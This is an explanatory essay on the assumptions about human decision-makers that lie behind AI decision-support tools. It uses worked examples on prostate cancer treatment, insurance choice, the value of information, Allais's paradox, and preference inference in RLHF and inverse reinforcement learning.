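# Models of the human decision-maker behind AI decision-support systems

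## What does a decision-support system assume about its user?

A decision-support system is software that gives information or recommendations while a person formally makes the decision. Examples include a program that estimates whether a defendant will miss trial, for a judge who is about to set bail, and a chatbot that a manager asks to compare two suppliers. The category is wide in medicine, where the FDA, the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, includes reminders, documentation templates and diagnostic support. Delegation means giving a machine some or all of the control over a decision. There is no sharp line between support and delegation, because a person can keep the formal power to decide and still do whatever the software suggests.

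The builders of a decision-support system must make assumptions about how people decide and why their decisions matter, because advice helps only a person who can use it. Turchi, Wilson and colleagues (2026) observe in *Addressing the Synergy Gap*, a map of the design choices behind joint human and AI decisions, that these assumptions often go unstated but still shape the design. Two models of the decision-maker dominate. One is the rational agent, who weighs the evidence and picks the act with the highest expected utility (the sum of each possible outcome's value times its probability). The other is the autonomous individual, a competent person whose choices express their own values.

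Both models have critics. Some argue that people get their wants, and much of their ability to decide, from others, and continue to depend on them. Others object that designers often treat emotion as interference, though it may carry information about what is at stake. The oldest objection goes back to Aristotle and concerns character. Good decisions require practical wisdom, a trained ability to see what a particular situation calls for, and people develop this ability by making decisions.

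The user of a decision-support system is often not the person with the most to lose. Turchi and colleagues distinguish decision-makers from decision-subjects, the people whom a decision is about. For example, a judge decides whether a defendant goes to jail. In medicine the roles overlap, because the patient is the subject of the decision but also shares the final say with a doctor who knows far more. Software that suits a doctor who has seen hundreds of such cases may work badly for a patient who faces the decision only once.

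### A choice about prostate cancer

A biopsy might show that a 74-year-old man has a slow-growing cancer that has not spread beyond his prostate. He and his doctor could choose surgery to remove the prostate, radiotherapy, or monitoring. Monitoring means regular blood tests, scans and repeat biopsies, with treatment only if the cancer advances.

*From Radical Treatment to Structured Active Surveillance* (Rodríguez-Parras, Román-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence on this choice. In the ProtecT trial, researchers randomly assigned 1,643 men to monitoring, surgery or radiotherapy. After a median of 15 years, prostate cancer had killed 3.1% of the monitored men, 2.2% of those assigned to surgery and 2.9% of those assigned to radiotherapy, and chance could explain these differences. The cancer had spread in 9.4% of the monitored men and in about 5% of each of the other groups. These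 figures do not apply directly to this patient, because more than a third of the participants had riskier cancers than his and monitoring then relied mainly on a blood test. In a later cohort of 2,155 men under closer surveillance, the estimated ten-year risk of dying from the cancer was 0.1%, although about half the men had treatment within that time. Surgery can damage urinary and sexual function, and radiotherapy can damage bowel and sexual function. European guidelines recommend active surveillance for men who can expect to live more than ten years. For other men they recommend watchful waiting, which treats symptoms and no longer aims at a cure. For this patient, frailty and any other illnesses matter more to that decision than his age of 74.

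Medical evidence narrows the choice of treatment for prostate cancer but doesn't settle it. *Utilization of artificial intelligence in prostate cancer detection* describes the decision between surgery and radiotherapy as "preference-sensitive", meaning that the better option depends on what the patient cares about. It also reports that researchers are developing models to predict success and side effects for an individual man under each treatment. Suppose a doctor has a tool built on such a model. She enters the test results, the tool estimates the outcomes of each option, the patient answers a few questions, and the tool ranks the options.

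*An online decision aid for patients with prostate cancer* describes a German program that has been in use for almost ten years. The urologist enters the clinical findings, the patient adds information about himself, and the program adapts its educational videos to the cancer's risk and the patient's life expectancy and erectile function.

### Where a model of the human enters

The imagined tool's design includes assumptions about people in four places: the standard for a good decision, the statistical model the software uses to infer what a person wants, the expectation of how people will use the advice, and the ideal of a decision-maker whose authority deserves respect.

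Evaluating a tool's advice requires a standard for good decisions. Gabriel, Antonoglou and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Code a Decision-Making Aid*, built a chatbot for meetings about prostate cancer treatment. They had earlier found that ChatGPT's recommendations agreed perfectly with the European guidelines, a test in which a good decision is whatever the guideline endorses. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) instead uses an idealized, rational decision-maker who must choose between a human's recommendation and an AI's. The appropriate level of reliance on the AI is the share of disagreements in which this decision-maker would side with the AI. If that share is 70%, doctors who side with the AI in 90% of disagreements rely on it too much.

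The best choice for the 74-year-old depends on the standard used to judge it. The guidelines favour monitoring if he can expect to live ten more years. If the standard is deaths from the cancer, the trial gives little reason to prefer one option over another. If the standard is the man's own goals, surgery could be right for him if the thought of an untreated cancer would torment him every day.

Ranking the options by his goals requires some view of what those goals are. Software has to infer them from his answers, his past choices or the choices of similar people, and each method requires an assumption about how what people do relates to what they want. A tool that learned from earlier patients might assign this man the preferences of other men of 74, some of whom may have just followed the first specialist they met. Koliou, Kourtidis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence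 and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* that a tool should not infer values from demographic data or hide value judgments in a ranking of options. They also distinguish prediction from recommendation, because an estimate of what will happen to a patient does not identify the best treatment for him.

Designers differ widely in how much they assume about how people use advice. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025) assumes little. It describes a system in which an AI agent shortlists actions based on the value it assigns to each, and the person picks from the shortlist. The paper models the person's way of choosing as an unknown policy plus random noise. This makes almost no assumptions about how people reason, though the system does take away their option of ignoring the software.

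American law appears to assume that health professionals can evaluate a system's recommendations for themselves. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains that a 2016 statute exempts some clinical software from regulation as a medical device. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists the conditions. One is that the software should let a health professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that he or she does not rely primarily on it.

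Users who read advice this way may be rare. Meyer (2024), in *Doing AI*, cites a review in which clinicians used decision support in an average of only 34.2% of the cases where they could have. Joshi and Chakraborty, in *AI in the Garbage Cans*, cite field studies in which experts welcomed AI but often did not accept its recommendations. The makers of the prostate tool may picture a doctor who compares its estimates with her own examination, but a doctor may just as well open it after making up her mind, and her patient may mistake a ranking for an instruction.

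A decision-support system may also assume that its user has the authority to decide. The German aid leaves the final decision with the patient and his urologist. To justify this, its makers need to believe only that the decision belongs to those two, not that they can forecast outcomes better than a program can. For the 74-year-old, that authority presupposes that he understands the options and that nobody has pushed him into his answer. Software cannot easily confirm either condition. Koliou and colleagues argue that neither a fluent answer from a chatbot nor a patient's success in explaining the information back to it establishes by itself that the patient has the capacity to decide or is deciding freely.

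These assumptions can contradict one another within a single product. For example, a tool's makers might promise that the patient decides, but score the tool by how often patients receive the treatment the guidelines recommend. If a healthy man who is expected to live another fifteen years chooses surgery when the guidelines recommend something else, the makers would count his choice as a failure, even though they promised him the decision.

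### Describing, judging and helping

Part of the confusion comes from mixing up three kinds of theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* distinguishes descriptive theories, which explain or predict the decisions people actually make, from normative theories, which set the standard for evaluating those decisions, and prescriptive theories, which recommend how people should decide. It gives the example of arithmetic, where the psychology of how children add is descriptive, the axioms that define addition are normative, and a school curriculum is prescriptive. The curriculum has to be consistent with the axioms, but it also has to suit how children learn, so it can't just present the axioms.

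The same is true of decisions, except that people disagree about the axioms. Experiments on risky choice suggest that people weigh a loss about twice as heavily as a gain of the same size, which is a descriptive finding. Whether the 74-year-old *should* weigh the loss of continence that heavily is a normative question, which experiments on other people's choices can't answer. A prescriptive tool might show him both how many men in a hundred keep their continence and how many lose it, so that his choice does not depend on the wording. According to Turchi and colleagues, designers with a normative outlook tend to offer optimal recommendations or flag departures from rational choice, while those with a descriptive outlook try to support the judgment people already use. Problems arise when a model built for one purpose is used for another without anyone noticing, as when a program fits a model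 to what patients chose and then presents the result as what the next patient ought to choose.

### From Herbert Simon to chatbots and agents

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published their axioms for expected utility in 1944. Within a few years Herbert Simon, an American social scientist who also helped found AI, objected that no real person could choose as the theory requires. The "economic man" of the textbooks has complete information about his options, foresees their consequences and can compute which is best. Simon's favourite counterexample was chess, where an exact calculation would have to evaluate more positions than there are molecules in the universe.

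His alternative was bounded rationality, which is decision-making under limits of time, attention and computing power. It often means settling for an option that is good enough. In satisficing, its best-known procedure, a person sets a minimum acceptable standard, called an aspiration level, then considers the options one at a time and takes the first that meets it. A patient who wants a low risk of dying from his cancer and no lasting damage to his bladder might consider monitoring, find that it meets both demands, and choose it without considering the remaining options.

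*Making Choices Rational*, an article on AI and organizations, argues that Simon studied the limits of rationality but never questioned rationality as the premise, though many readers think he broke with the idea of the rational agent. The article finds six assumptions in his work: individuals make decisions; they do so by comparing consequences; decisions solve problems; efficiency and optimization are the criteria; decisions lead to action; and a rational decision benefits the person who makes it. Organization theorists have disputed all six. James March, for instance, described people who decide by asking what someone in their role does in a situation like theirs, without comparing consequences. A doctor decides this way when she tells her patient about monitoring because doctors owe patients the truth.

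The argument is largely right about Simon's early work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy confirms that his first writings kept expected utility as the standard of rational choice, and quotes his remark that people "satisfice because they have not the wits to maximize". The argument fits later work on bounded rationality less well. Researchers have since found that simple rules can beat more elaborate statistical methods when data are scarce, so in those cases a rule of thumb is not a poor substitute for the optimum.

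Simon applied his view of decisions to software. He and Allen Newell wrote the General Problem Solver, an early AI program that searched for a sequence of steps from a starting state to a goal. Simon hoped such programs would make members of organizations more rational. Others pursued the same goal by different means. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed studies in which simple statistical formulas predicted outcomes better than clinicians' intuition did. Decision analysts began to help clients break a choice into options, probabilities and values. Meyer describes the optimism of the 1960s, when some expected scientific methods of management to replace human decision-makers, and the disappointment of the 1980s, when practitioners lost interest in the mathematics.

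Decision-support systems proper date from the 1970s. According to *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), a paper on military uses, the early ones relied on intricate decision trees, to which developers gradually added knowledge of the field. Developers of expert systems went further and wrote down specialists' rules, but specialists cannot state much of what they know. Machine learning avoided this problem by extracting patterns from data. It also brought in data scientists, a new profession with its own idea of a rational decision. Joshi and Chakraborty, who watched data scientists and managers at three large banks, found that the managers started with a problem and looked for a solution, while the data scientists started with a pattern in the data and looked for a problem it might solve.

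*Making Choices Rational* contends that Simon's assumptions survived these changes in technology. Peak AI, a vendor it cites, complains in its marketing that when humans decide, "our emotions creep in". At a health insurer that was introducing AI to check claims, a team leader said that new clerks could now be fully operational within a week because they no longer needed the same expertise. Advertisements and one insurer show that the old vocabulary is still in use, but they are weak evidence for the article's larger claim that this vocabulary changes how people in organizations decide.

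*Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026) recounts that, with machine learning, researchers began to study how far people rely on a system's output and how far they should. Generative AI has widened the options again, and some prototypes now help users evaluate alternatives without recommending one. In offices, there is often pressure in the opposite direction, to have systems recommend an action. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) argues that once a system routinely delivers proposals that fit a manager's schedule and come with a plausible justification, decision support starts to work as "delegated judgement". An agent, a system that carries out tasks as well as answering questions, can then act on the proposal itself. The prostate tool could likewise go from estimating risks to drafting the treatment plan and booking the operating theatre, while the patient and his doctor still signed the form.

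## What is the rational agent, and how is it built into software?

To find the act with the highest expected utility, the rational agent needs a probability for everything that might happen and a number, called a utility, for how good or bad each outcome would be. When evidence arrives, the agent revises the probabilities by Bayes' rule. Designers rely on this model, despite Simon's objection that no real person could choose this way, because they can use it to determine what a person should do with a piece of advice and how much the advice is worth.

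### The axioms behind expected utility

Von Neumann and Morgenstern started with four assumptions, or axioms, about preferences among gambles. A gamble is a set of outcomes with a probability for each. They derived from these axioms that rational people maximize expected utility.

- Completeness: given any two gambles, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
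- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: a person who prefers A to B also prefers a 50% chance of A to a 50% chance of B, if the other 50% is the same in both cases. The same goes for any other probability above zero.

Their theorem shows that anyone whose preferences satisfy all four axioms chooses as if they assigned a number to each outcome and took the gamble with the highest average. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, calls this "best-average-case decision making".

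Continuity lets an analyst assign numerical utilities to outcomes. For the 74-year-old with prostate cancer, the analyst sets full recovery at 1 and death from the cancer at 0, then asks him to compare living with incontinence to a gamble that brings full recovery with probability *p* and death otherwise. If he is indifferent when *p* is 90%, incontinence has a utility of 0.9. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as on a thermometer, but once the analyst has fixed them, the man's preferences determine every other utility.

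The theorem does not specify what the rational agent should want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* calls this a minimal account of rationality because it sets aside which desires are appropriate and which beliefs are reasonable. The agent does not have to calculate anything either. Encyclopedia.com's *Decision Theory* explains that expected utility is a way to assess the results of a decision procedure, and that people can meet the standard without having the concept.

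Philosophers disagree about how far rationality requires people to satisfy the axioms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many hold that it does not require completeness. A patient may have no view about how many months of life a working bladder is worth, which is not obviously irrational. Most decision theorists follow Richard Jeffrey in requiring only that a person could fill such gaps in their preferences without contradiction. Meacham and Weisberg, in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, go further and argue that such theorems cannot justify maximizing expected utility at all. The theorem describes only people who already satisfy the axioms and does not give others a reason to satisfy them.

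### An insurance decision

Kempt, Colombo and Nagel (2024) illustrate the model in *Human-Machine Relations and Relational Autonomy* with a person choosing health insurance for the next ten years. She thinks she has a 20% chance of health problems. The numbers under "Ill" and "Healthy" are her utilities, which reflect her fear of being ill without insurance and her annoyance at paying for cover she does not use.

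| Plan | Ill (20%) | Healthy (80%) | Expected utility | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premium | 6 | 3 | 3.6 | 3 |
| Basic | 4 | 5 | 4.8 | 4 |
| None | 0 | 10 | 8 | 0 |

The expected utility of the premium plan is 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.6. The same calculation gives 4.8 for the basic plan and 8 for no insurance, so a rational agent with these beliefs and preferences buys no insurance.

Maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst case, picks the basic plan instead, because its worst case is 4. Kempt and colleagues treat the choice of rule as an expression of the person's attitude to risk, and describe maximin as exceptionally pessimistic. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, maximin is irrational because it violates continuity, since it ranks a gamble with any chance of disaster, however small, no higher than the disaster itself.

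If this person maximized expected utility, she would never choose the basic plan, whatever her chance of illness. The basic plan beats no insurance only if that chance is above 5/9, and it beats the premium plan only if the chance is below 1/2. She should go without insurance if the chance is below 7/13, or about 54%, and buy the premium plan if it is higher.

The person and the software could each supply part of this calculation. The utilities have to come from her, but the 20% could come from elsewhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* notes that the mathematics works equally well whether the probabilities are the agent's own degrees of belief, objective chances, or the beliefs that the evidence warrants. A program with good health data could therefore replace her guess about the risk without changing her utilities.

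### The value of information

Suppose she can take a free test before choosing. It comes back positive for 90% of people who will fall ill and 10% of people who won't. Out of 1,000 people like her, 200 will fall ill, and 180 of them will test positive. So will 80 of the 800 who stay healthy. If she tests positive, her probability of illness should therefore rise from 20% to 69%, because 180 of the 260 people with positive results will fall ill. If she tests negative, it should fall to just under 3%. This calculation, called Bayesian updating, combines the initial probability of illness with how often each result occurs in people who will and won't fall ill.

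At 69% she should buy the premium plan, and at 3% she should go without insurance. If all 1,000 people followed this rule, their average utility would be (180 × 6 + 80 × 3 + 20 × 0 + 720 × 10) / 1,000, or 8.52. Without the test it was 8, so the test is worth 0.52. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines the value of information as this difference, the expected payoff of a rational agent who has the signal minus the expected payoff of one who chooses without it.

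Free information never has negative value for a rational agent. She could always ignore the test and keep her average of 8. She changes her plan only when the result makes another plan look better, so on average she cannot lose. She can still do worse in a single case, like the 80 healthy people who get false alarms, buy premium insurance and end up with 3 instead of 10.

Information has a positive value only if it could change the decision. A weaker test might come back positive for 60% of future patients and 20% of healthy people. A positive result would then raise her probability to just 43%, which is still below 54%. She would go without insurance whatever the result, so the test would have no value to her, even though it gave her true information.

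This model suggests that designers should display calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 20% of the people who see a figure of 20% do fall ill. Each user can then apply her own utilities. A more anxious customer might want insurance at a risk of 10%, and a system that gave only a recommendation would have to guess her threshold. The model also suggests that designers should add information freely, because a rational user can only gain from it.

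Guo and colleagues refine the second lesson by measuring how much a signal adds to the information already contained in a person's decisions. If an AI system detects only the tumours that a radiologist already sees, it adds almost nothing, however accurate it is. They propose that designers use the measure to choose between models and to decide which explanations to display. In their experiment, people improved more over their unaided decisions when the AI model had more of this complementary information. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) argues that a higher score on a fixed benchmark is evidence that a model's output has become more valuable by itself, but that assistance depends on the joint value of the output and what the person knows.

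All these quantities measure what a signal *could* contribute. A real user may misread the signal or give it the wrong weight, and reading it takes time.

### Decision analysis and early expert systems

In the 1960s Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford, and others turned the theory into a consulting practice called decision analysis. Henrion, Breese and Horvitz, in *Decision Analysis and Expert Systems* (1991), describe its strategy as "divide and conquer". The analyst breaks the client's choice into simpler judgments, then combines them using expected utility to produce a recommendation. The analyst adds a detail to the model only if it is likely to change that recommendation.

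Early programs for medical diagnosis used the same mathematics, but a full model required too many probabilities for an expert to supply. With ten diseases that could occur in any combination and twenty possible findings, it needed more than a billion. Programmers therefore assumed that each patient had only one disease and that, given the disease, the findings were independent. This cut the number to 209. Critics called the method "Idiot's Bayes", but it could work well. In the early 1970s, a system built by de Dombal and his colleagues diagnosed acute abdominal pain correctly in over 90% of cases, while expert physicians averaged between 65% and 80%.

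Enthusiasm still faded, which Henrion and colleagues blame on the crude assumptions, but also on poor interfaces and a lack of attention to how doctors work. They conclude that better diagnosis was not enough to get a system accepted. The rational-agent model does not predict this, since a rational doctor would have used the better source.

Rule-based expert systems took over. MYCIN, which helped physicians diagnose bacterial infections, attached a "certainty factor" between −1 and 1 to each rule. These numbers recorded how far evidence should change a belief but not how common each disease was, so MYCIN in effect treated all infections as equally likely before it considered the evidence. Omissions like this matter in medicine because a fairly common disease can look like a rare one, as glandular fever can look like Hodgkin's disease in a lymph node biopsy.

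By the late 1980s some AI researchers wanted to return to probability. Horvitz, Breese and Henrion, in *Decision Theory in Expert Systems and Artificial Intelligence* (1988), surveyed how decision theory could help with inference, the encoding of expert knowledge and explanation. A central tool was the influence diagram, which Howard and James Matheson had presented in 1981 as a network that represents a decision in a form both people and computers can read. In one diagram, for a patient with heart disease, rectangles stand for two decisions, whether to have an angiogram (an image of the arteries) and whether to have bypass surgery. Ovals stand for uncertainties, such as the extent of the disease and whether he will have a heart attack. Arrows into the surgery decision show what he will know when he makes it, including the angiogram's result. A diamond stands for his utility, which depends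 on years of life, quality of life and cost.

This diagram represents every part of the rational agent. Software can use it to calculate which surgery decision has the highest expected utility after each possible angiogram result, and whether the angiogram is worth having. The patient's values are explicit, so another patient can replace them with his own. But practising analysts found that clients who received only a list of expected utilities were unlikely to act on it. Clients most valued seeing which assumptions the recommendation depended on.

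### The rational agent as a benchmark

Researchers also use the rational agent to evaluate people's decisions. *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2025) gives the example of an experiment in which participants see a flight's details and an AI's prediction about delays, then decide whether to book. They gain 0.5 for booking a flight that is on time and lose 1 for booking one that is late. If they decline, they lose 0.5 when the flight is on time and gain 0.8 when it is late. With these payoffs, a rational agent books whenever the chance of delay is below about 36%. A participant who books when the chance is 30% has therefore decided well even if the plane is late, because the benchmark is the best response to the information available at the time.

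Hullman and colleagues divide the gap between a participant and the rational agent into four kinds of loss:

- Prior loss: she starts with a wrong idea of how often flights are late.
- Receiver loss: she misreads the display, for instance by taking 30% for 80%.
- Updating loss: she reads the prediction correctly but gives it too much or too little weight.
- Optimization loss: she arrives at the right probability and still picks the wrong act, such as refusing to book at 30%.

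These losses have different remedies. Figures on past delays could reduce prior loss, a clearer chart could reduce receiver loss, and a tool that recommends an act could help a user who makes a mistake at the last step. Misunderstanding the task can contribute to all four losses.

Losses of this kind are informative only if participants had a fair chance to find the right answer. Hullman and colleagues examined 46 experiments on AI-assisted decisions, published between 2018 and 2021. Researchers drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions from 39 of them, but only 10 of those 39 gave participants enough information, in at least one version of the experiment, for a rational agent to identify the best decision. This weakens much of the evidence that people use advice badly, though it does not show that they use it well.

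*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* divides lost performance differently, into the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely overall and the loss from following it in the wrong cases. It applies this split to an experiment in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help. The original researchers had suspected over-reliance, which means following machine advice when it is wrong. Participants did side with the AI more often than a rational agent would have, but this reduced their performance only a little. Most of the loss came from siding with it on the wrong questions, so a general warning to trust the AI less would have addressed the smaller problem.

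The paper also reanalyses an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than the participants that even a rational agent would have gained little from their judgments. This made complementarity, where a person and an AI together do better than either alone, hardly possible.

The benchmark requires a payoff for every outcome. Researchers can announce the payoffs in an experiment, but for the man with prostate cancer, they depend on how he feels about incontinence and an untreated tumour. An outsider who calculates how far he falls short of rationality therefore has to guess the most important numbers.

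### A good prediction and a wrong belief

Even perfect reasoning does not guarantee that a good prediction helps. *2-Step Agent* (Nyberg, Tugnoli and colleagues, 2026) simulates a doctor who updates by Bayes' rule and receives forecasts from a program that has learned from past patients. The program forecasts an outcome that treatment can change, but treatment is not among its inputs. The right response to a forecast therefore depends on how similar patients were treated in the past, which the forecast leaves out. Suppose the program predicts that a cancer patient will live for two months. If similar patients had hardly any treatment, heavy treatment might give him longer. If they had the heaviest treatment available, giving him the same would probably just add to his suffering.

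In the simulation, each unit of a drug adds one month of life. The program learns from 1,000 past patients to predict survival from body weight. The doctor sees the prediction for one new patient and chooses between 10 and 20 units, giving the larger dose only if she expects it to add more than five months. The researchers gave her one false belief at a time and ran each version 50 times.

The prediction largely corrected the doctor when she was wrong about how well the drug works, and over some of the range her patients did better as a result. But it could mislead her about the drug when she was wrong about the doses that past patients had received, and in some versions her patients did worse than they would have without the program. She can't tell from an unexpectedly poor forecast alone whether the drug is weaker than she thought or past patients got less of it than she thought.

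A worked example in the paper, put here in medical terms, shows the mechanism. Treatment is measured in units above or below a standard dose, and each extra unit improves a patient's outcome by 1. Past patients averaged one unit above the standard. For a patient whose outcome would be 1 at the standard dose, the program correctly predicts 2. The doctor was planning to give him one extra unit, which would have produced that outcome. But she is wrongly convinced that past patients averaged one unit below the standard, so she can explain the good forecast only by concluding that less treatment is better. She switches to the standard dose, and his outcome is 1 instead of 2.

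The forecast in this example is perfectly calibrated, and the doctor reasons without error. The guarantee about free information still holds in the sense that she expects the forecast to help, but it concerns the average implied by her beliefs, and one of those beliefs is false. In Hullman and colleagues' terms, the entire loss is prior loss. Nyberg and colleagues point out that making the user more rational would not fix it. Telling her what treatment past patients received would prevent the loss, because she would conclude that the extra unit helps and keep to her original plan.

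These simulations use artificial data, simple linear relationships and a single forecast per doctor, and they assume that doctors update by Bayes' rule, which real doctors don't do. They show that the harm is possible, and therefore that calibration is not a sufficient goal for designers, but they don't show how often the harm happens. The problem arises when the user's act affects the predicted outcome, as it does for the prostate tool, but not in the insurance example, where buying a policy doesn't change the chance of illness.

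### Allais's objection

Maurice Allais, a French economist, challenged the axioms in the early 1950s. He posed two choices. The first is between $1 million for certain and a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. Many people take the sure million in the first choice and the chance of $5 million in the second.

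No set of utilities can produce both answers. Both choices can be described as a lottery with 100 tickets. Tickets 12 to 100 pay $1 million under either option in the first choice, and nothing under either option in the second. Independence requires a person to ignore tickets that pay the same under either option. The remaining eleven tickets offer the same options in both choices: either all eleven pay $1 million, or one pays nothing and ten pay $5 million. Someone who prefers to have all eleven pay $1 million in one choice should therefore prefer it in the other.

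Defenders of expected utility often reply that it is a standard for how people should choose, not a description of how they do. Henrion and colleagues accept that people depart from it in consistent ways, and see this as the reason to build decision aids, just as people's weakness at mental arithmetic is a reason to build calculators. This answers critics who say only that the theory predicts behaviour badly, but not Allais, who disputed the standard itself. He thought a careful person could depart from expected utility and be right, because certainty has a value that averages leave out. The calculator comparison does not address his objection, because everyone agrees on what a calculator should display.

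The American statistician Leonard Savage, a defender of the axioms, admitted that he had first chosen as Allais predicted. After laying out the problem as lottery tickets, he changed his mind and called his first answer a mistake. Other people study the same tickets and keep their original choices. Some defenders instead count regret as part of the outcome, so that getting nothing after refusing a sure million is worse than getting nothing through ordinary bad luck. That makes the choices consistent, but if any feeling can count as part of an outcome, the axioms rule out very little.

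The dispute affects what a tool should do with a patient's answers. A man might accept serious side effects to reduce his risk of dying from cancer from 1% to zero, but refuse them to reduce it from 11% to 10%. If the outcomes are otherwise the same, a program that maximizes expected utility has to value the two reductions equally, so it would treat his preference as an error. He might reply, as Allais did, that eliminating a risk is worth more to him than reducing it by the same amount.

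## How does a system infer what a person wants?

Few people could write down their own utilities, so software usually has to infer them from what people do. In the 1930s and 1940s, the American economist Paul Samuelson developed the theory of revealed preference, which assumes that people choose what they prefer. Under this theory, a man who could have had surgery but chose monitoring prefers monitoring. AI researchers later adopted this assumption and added mathematics to allow for mistakes in people's choices.

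### From choices to reward functions

In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and learns which ones earn the most reward, a number that its designers define. Around 2000, Stuart Russell, Andrew Ng and others worked on the reverse problem, called inverse reinforcement learning. It starts with a person's behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it, meaning a rule that scores each action in each situation. For example, a program that inferred that a taxi driver wants to arrive quickly without frightening her passengers could plan a route on new roads, where it would have none of her driving to copy, and might even drive better than she does.

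Chatbot developers use a related method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People read two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Developers then fit a reward model, a program that scores each answer, so that the scores make people's picks as likely as possible. Finally, they train the chatbot to write answers that score highly.

This approach dominates research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examined 94 alignment papers and found that 79% did not define values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 87% relied on maximizing utility. The sample probably exaggerates the pattern, because the researchers collected papers that cite four influential works, most of which are about learning from human feedback.

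### The Boltzmann formula

Both methods need an assumption about how often people choose what they want. The usual one is Boltzmann rationality, which borrows a formula from physics. It assumes that people choose better options more often, with random errors that become rarer as the gap between the options grows. For two options A and B with expected utilities U(A) and U(B), the probability of choosing A is:

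P(A) = e^(β × U(A)) / (e^(β × U(A)) + e^(β × U(B)))

The rationality parameter β represents how reliably the person chooses the better option. Suppose A has a utility of 2 and B has a utility of 1. The person chooses A 73% of the time if β is 1, and 95% of the time if β is 3. If β is 0, they choose each option half the time, and as β grows, their choices approach those of a rational agent who always picks the better option. A larger gap in utility has a similar effect. If A's utility were 6 instead of 2, even a person with a β of 1 would choose it 99% of the time. Researchers also use this kind of noisy chooser in the off-switch game, a model of when a machine should let a person turn it off.

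Software uses the formula in reverse to infer utilities from choices. If a person with a β of 1 picks A in 73 of 100 choices, A's utility is probably about 1 higher than B's. The software can estimate this difference only because the person sometimes picks B by mistake. If they always picked A, their choices would show that A is better, but not by how much.

Choices alone do not reveal β, though. A person who picks A 95% of the time could be a careless chooser with a strong preference (a β of 1 and a gap of 3) or a careful chooser with a mild one (a β of 3 and a gap of 1). Developers usually fix β at a constant.

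The formula also assumes that people already know what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) covers users who are still finding out, such as a viewer who tries several genres of film before settling on thrillers. An observer sees what she watches but not how much she enjoys it. If the observer assumes only that her choices improve until, on average, she loses almost nothing by them, it can do nearly as well as she does by repeating her latest choice. However, the researchers prove that under that assumption no method can reliably recover how much she likes everything else. If she instead follows the Boltzmann formula, with a known β and increasingly accurate estimates of her own tastes, the frequencies of her choices reveal her relative utilities. Both results require many repeated choices, so they don't apply to a decision usually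 made once, such as a patient's choice of cancer treatment.

### What the formula rules out

Under the Boltzmann formula, a person choosing between two options never picks the worse one more than half the time. If some bias leads 75 out of 100 people to the worse option, software with a β of 1 will estimate that option's utility as about 1.1 higher than the other's. Another positive value of β would change the size of the gap but not which option is rated higher. The formula also does not account for wording. If a man's answer depends on whether he hears how many patients keep their continence or how many lose it, the software can only treat the difference as chance or as a change in what he wants.

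The formula can also mispredict choices when options are very similar. Suppose a man is equally likely to choose monitoring or surgery, and his doctor then mentions a second surgical technique that he considers just as good as the first. The formula gives each of the three options a probability of one third, so the predicted chance of monitoring falls from 50% to 33%. But if he first decides whether to have surgery at all, the chance of monitoring should stay at 50%.

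*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that random error cannot explain how people depart from optimal choices. People overweight losses, misjudge small probabilities and, as Simon said, stop searching when they find something good enough. These errors are consistent in direction, so collecting more data does not cancel them out.

A chatbot that helps with a decision may not need an explicit formula to infer what its user wants, but it can still overestimate how rational people are. In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (2024), Ryan Liu, Jiayi Geng and colleagues compared predictions from GPT-4o and other models of its generation with a large set of human decisions. The predictions were closer to those of a simple theory, in which people choose the option with the highest average payoff, than to people's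 actual choices. People also tend to assume that others are rational, and the models' inferences about what a chooser wanted correlated strongly with those people made. A user might therefore find a chatbot's interpretation of their wishes natural even when it is wrong.

### Why behaviour cannot separate wants from errors

A better theory of human error would help, but researchers cannot get one from behaviour alone. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) models a person as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all of the person's biases. An observer sees only the actions, and many combinations of reward function and planner produce the same actions.

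A man who attends every appointment to monitor his cancer may want to stay alive and be good at pursuing that goal. He may instead want the cancer to kill him but be so bad at pursuing that goal that he always does the opposite of what would achieve it. Or he may want nothing and attend out of habit. All three explanations fit everything he has done and predict the same actions in every future situation, so further observation cannot distinguish them. To help him, a system would need to know which is true.

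When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Putting a minus sign in front of both the goal and the planner turns the man who competently pursues survival into the man who perfectly fails to pursue death, so the two programs are almost equally long. Explanations that nobody would take seriously, such as that the man wants nothing, are among the shortest.

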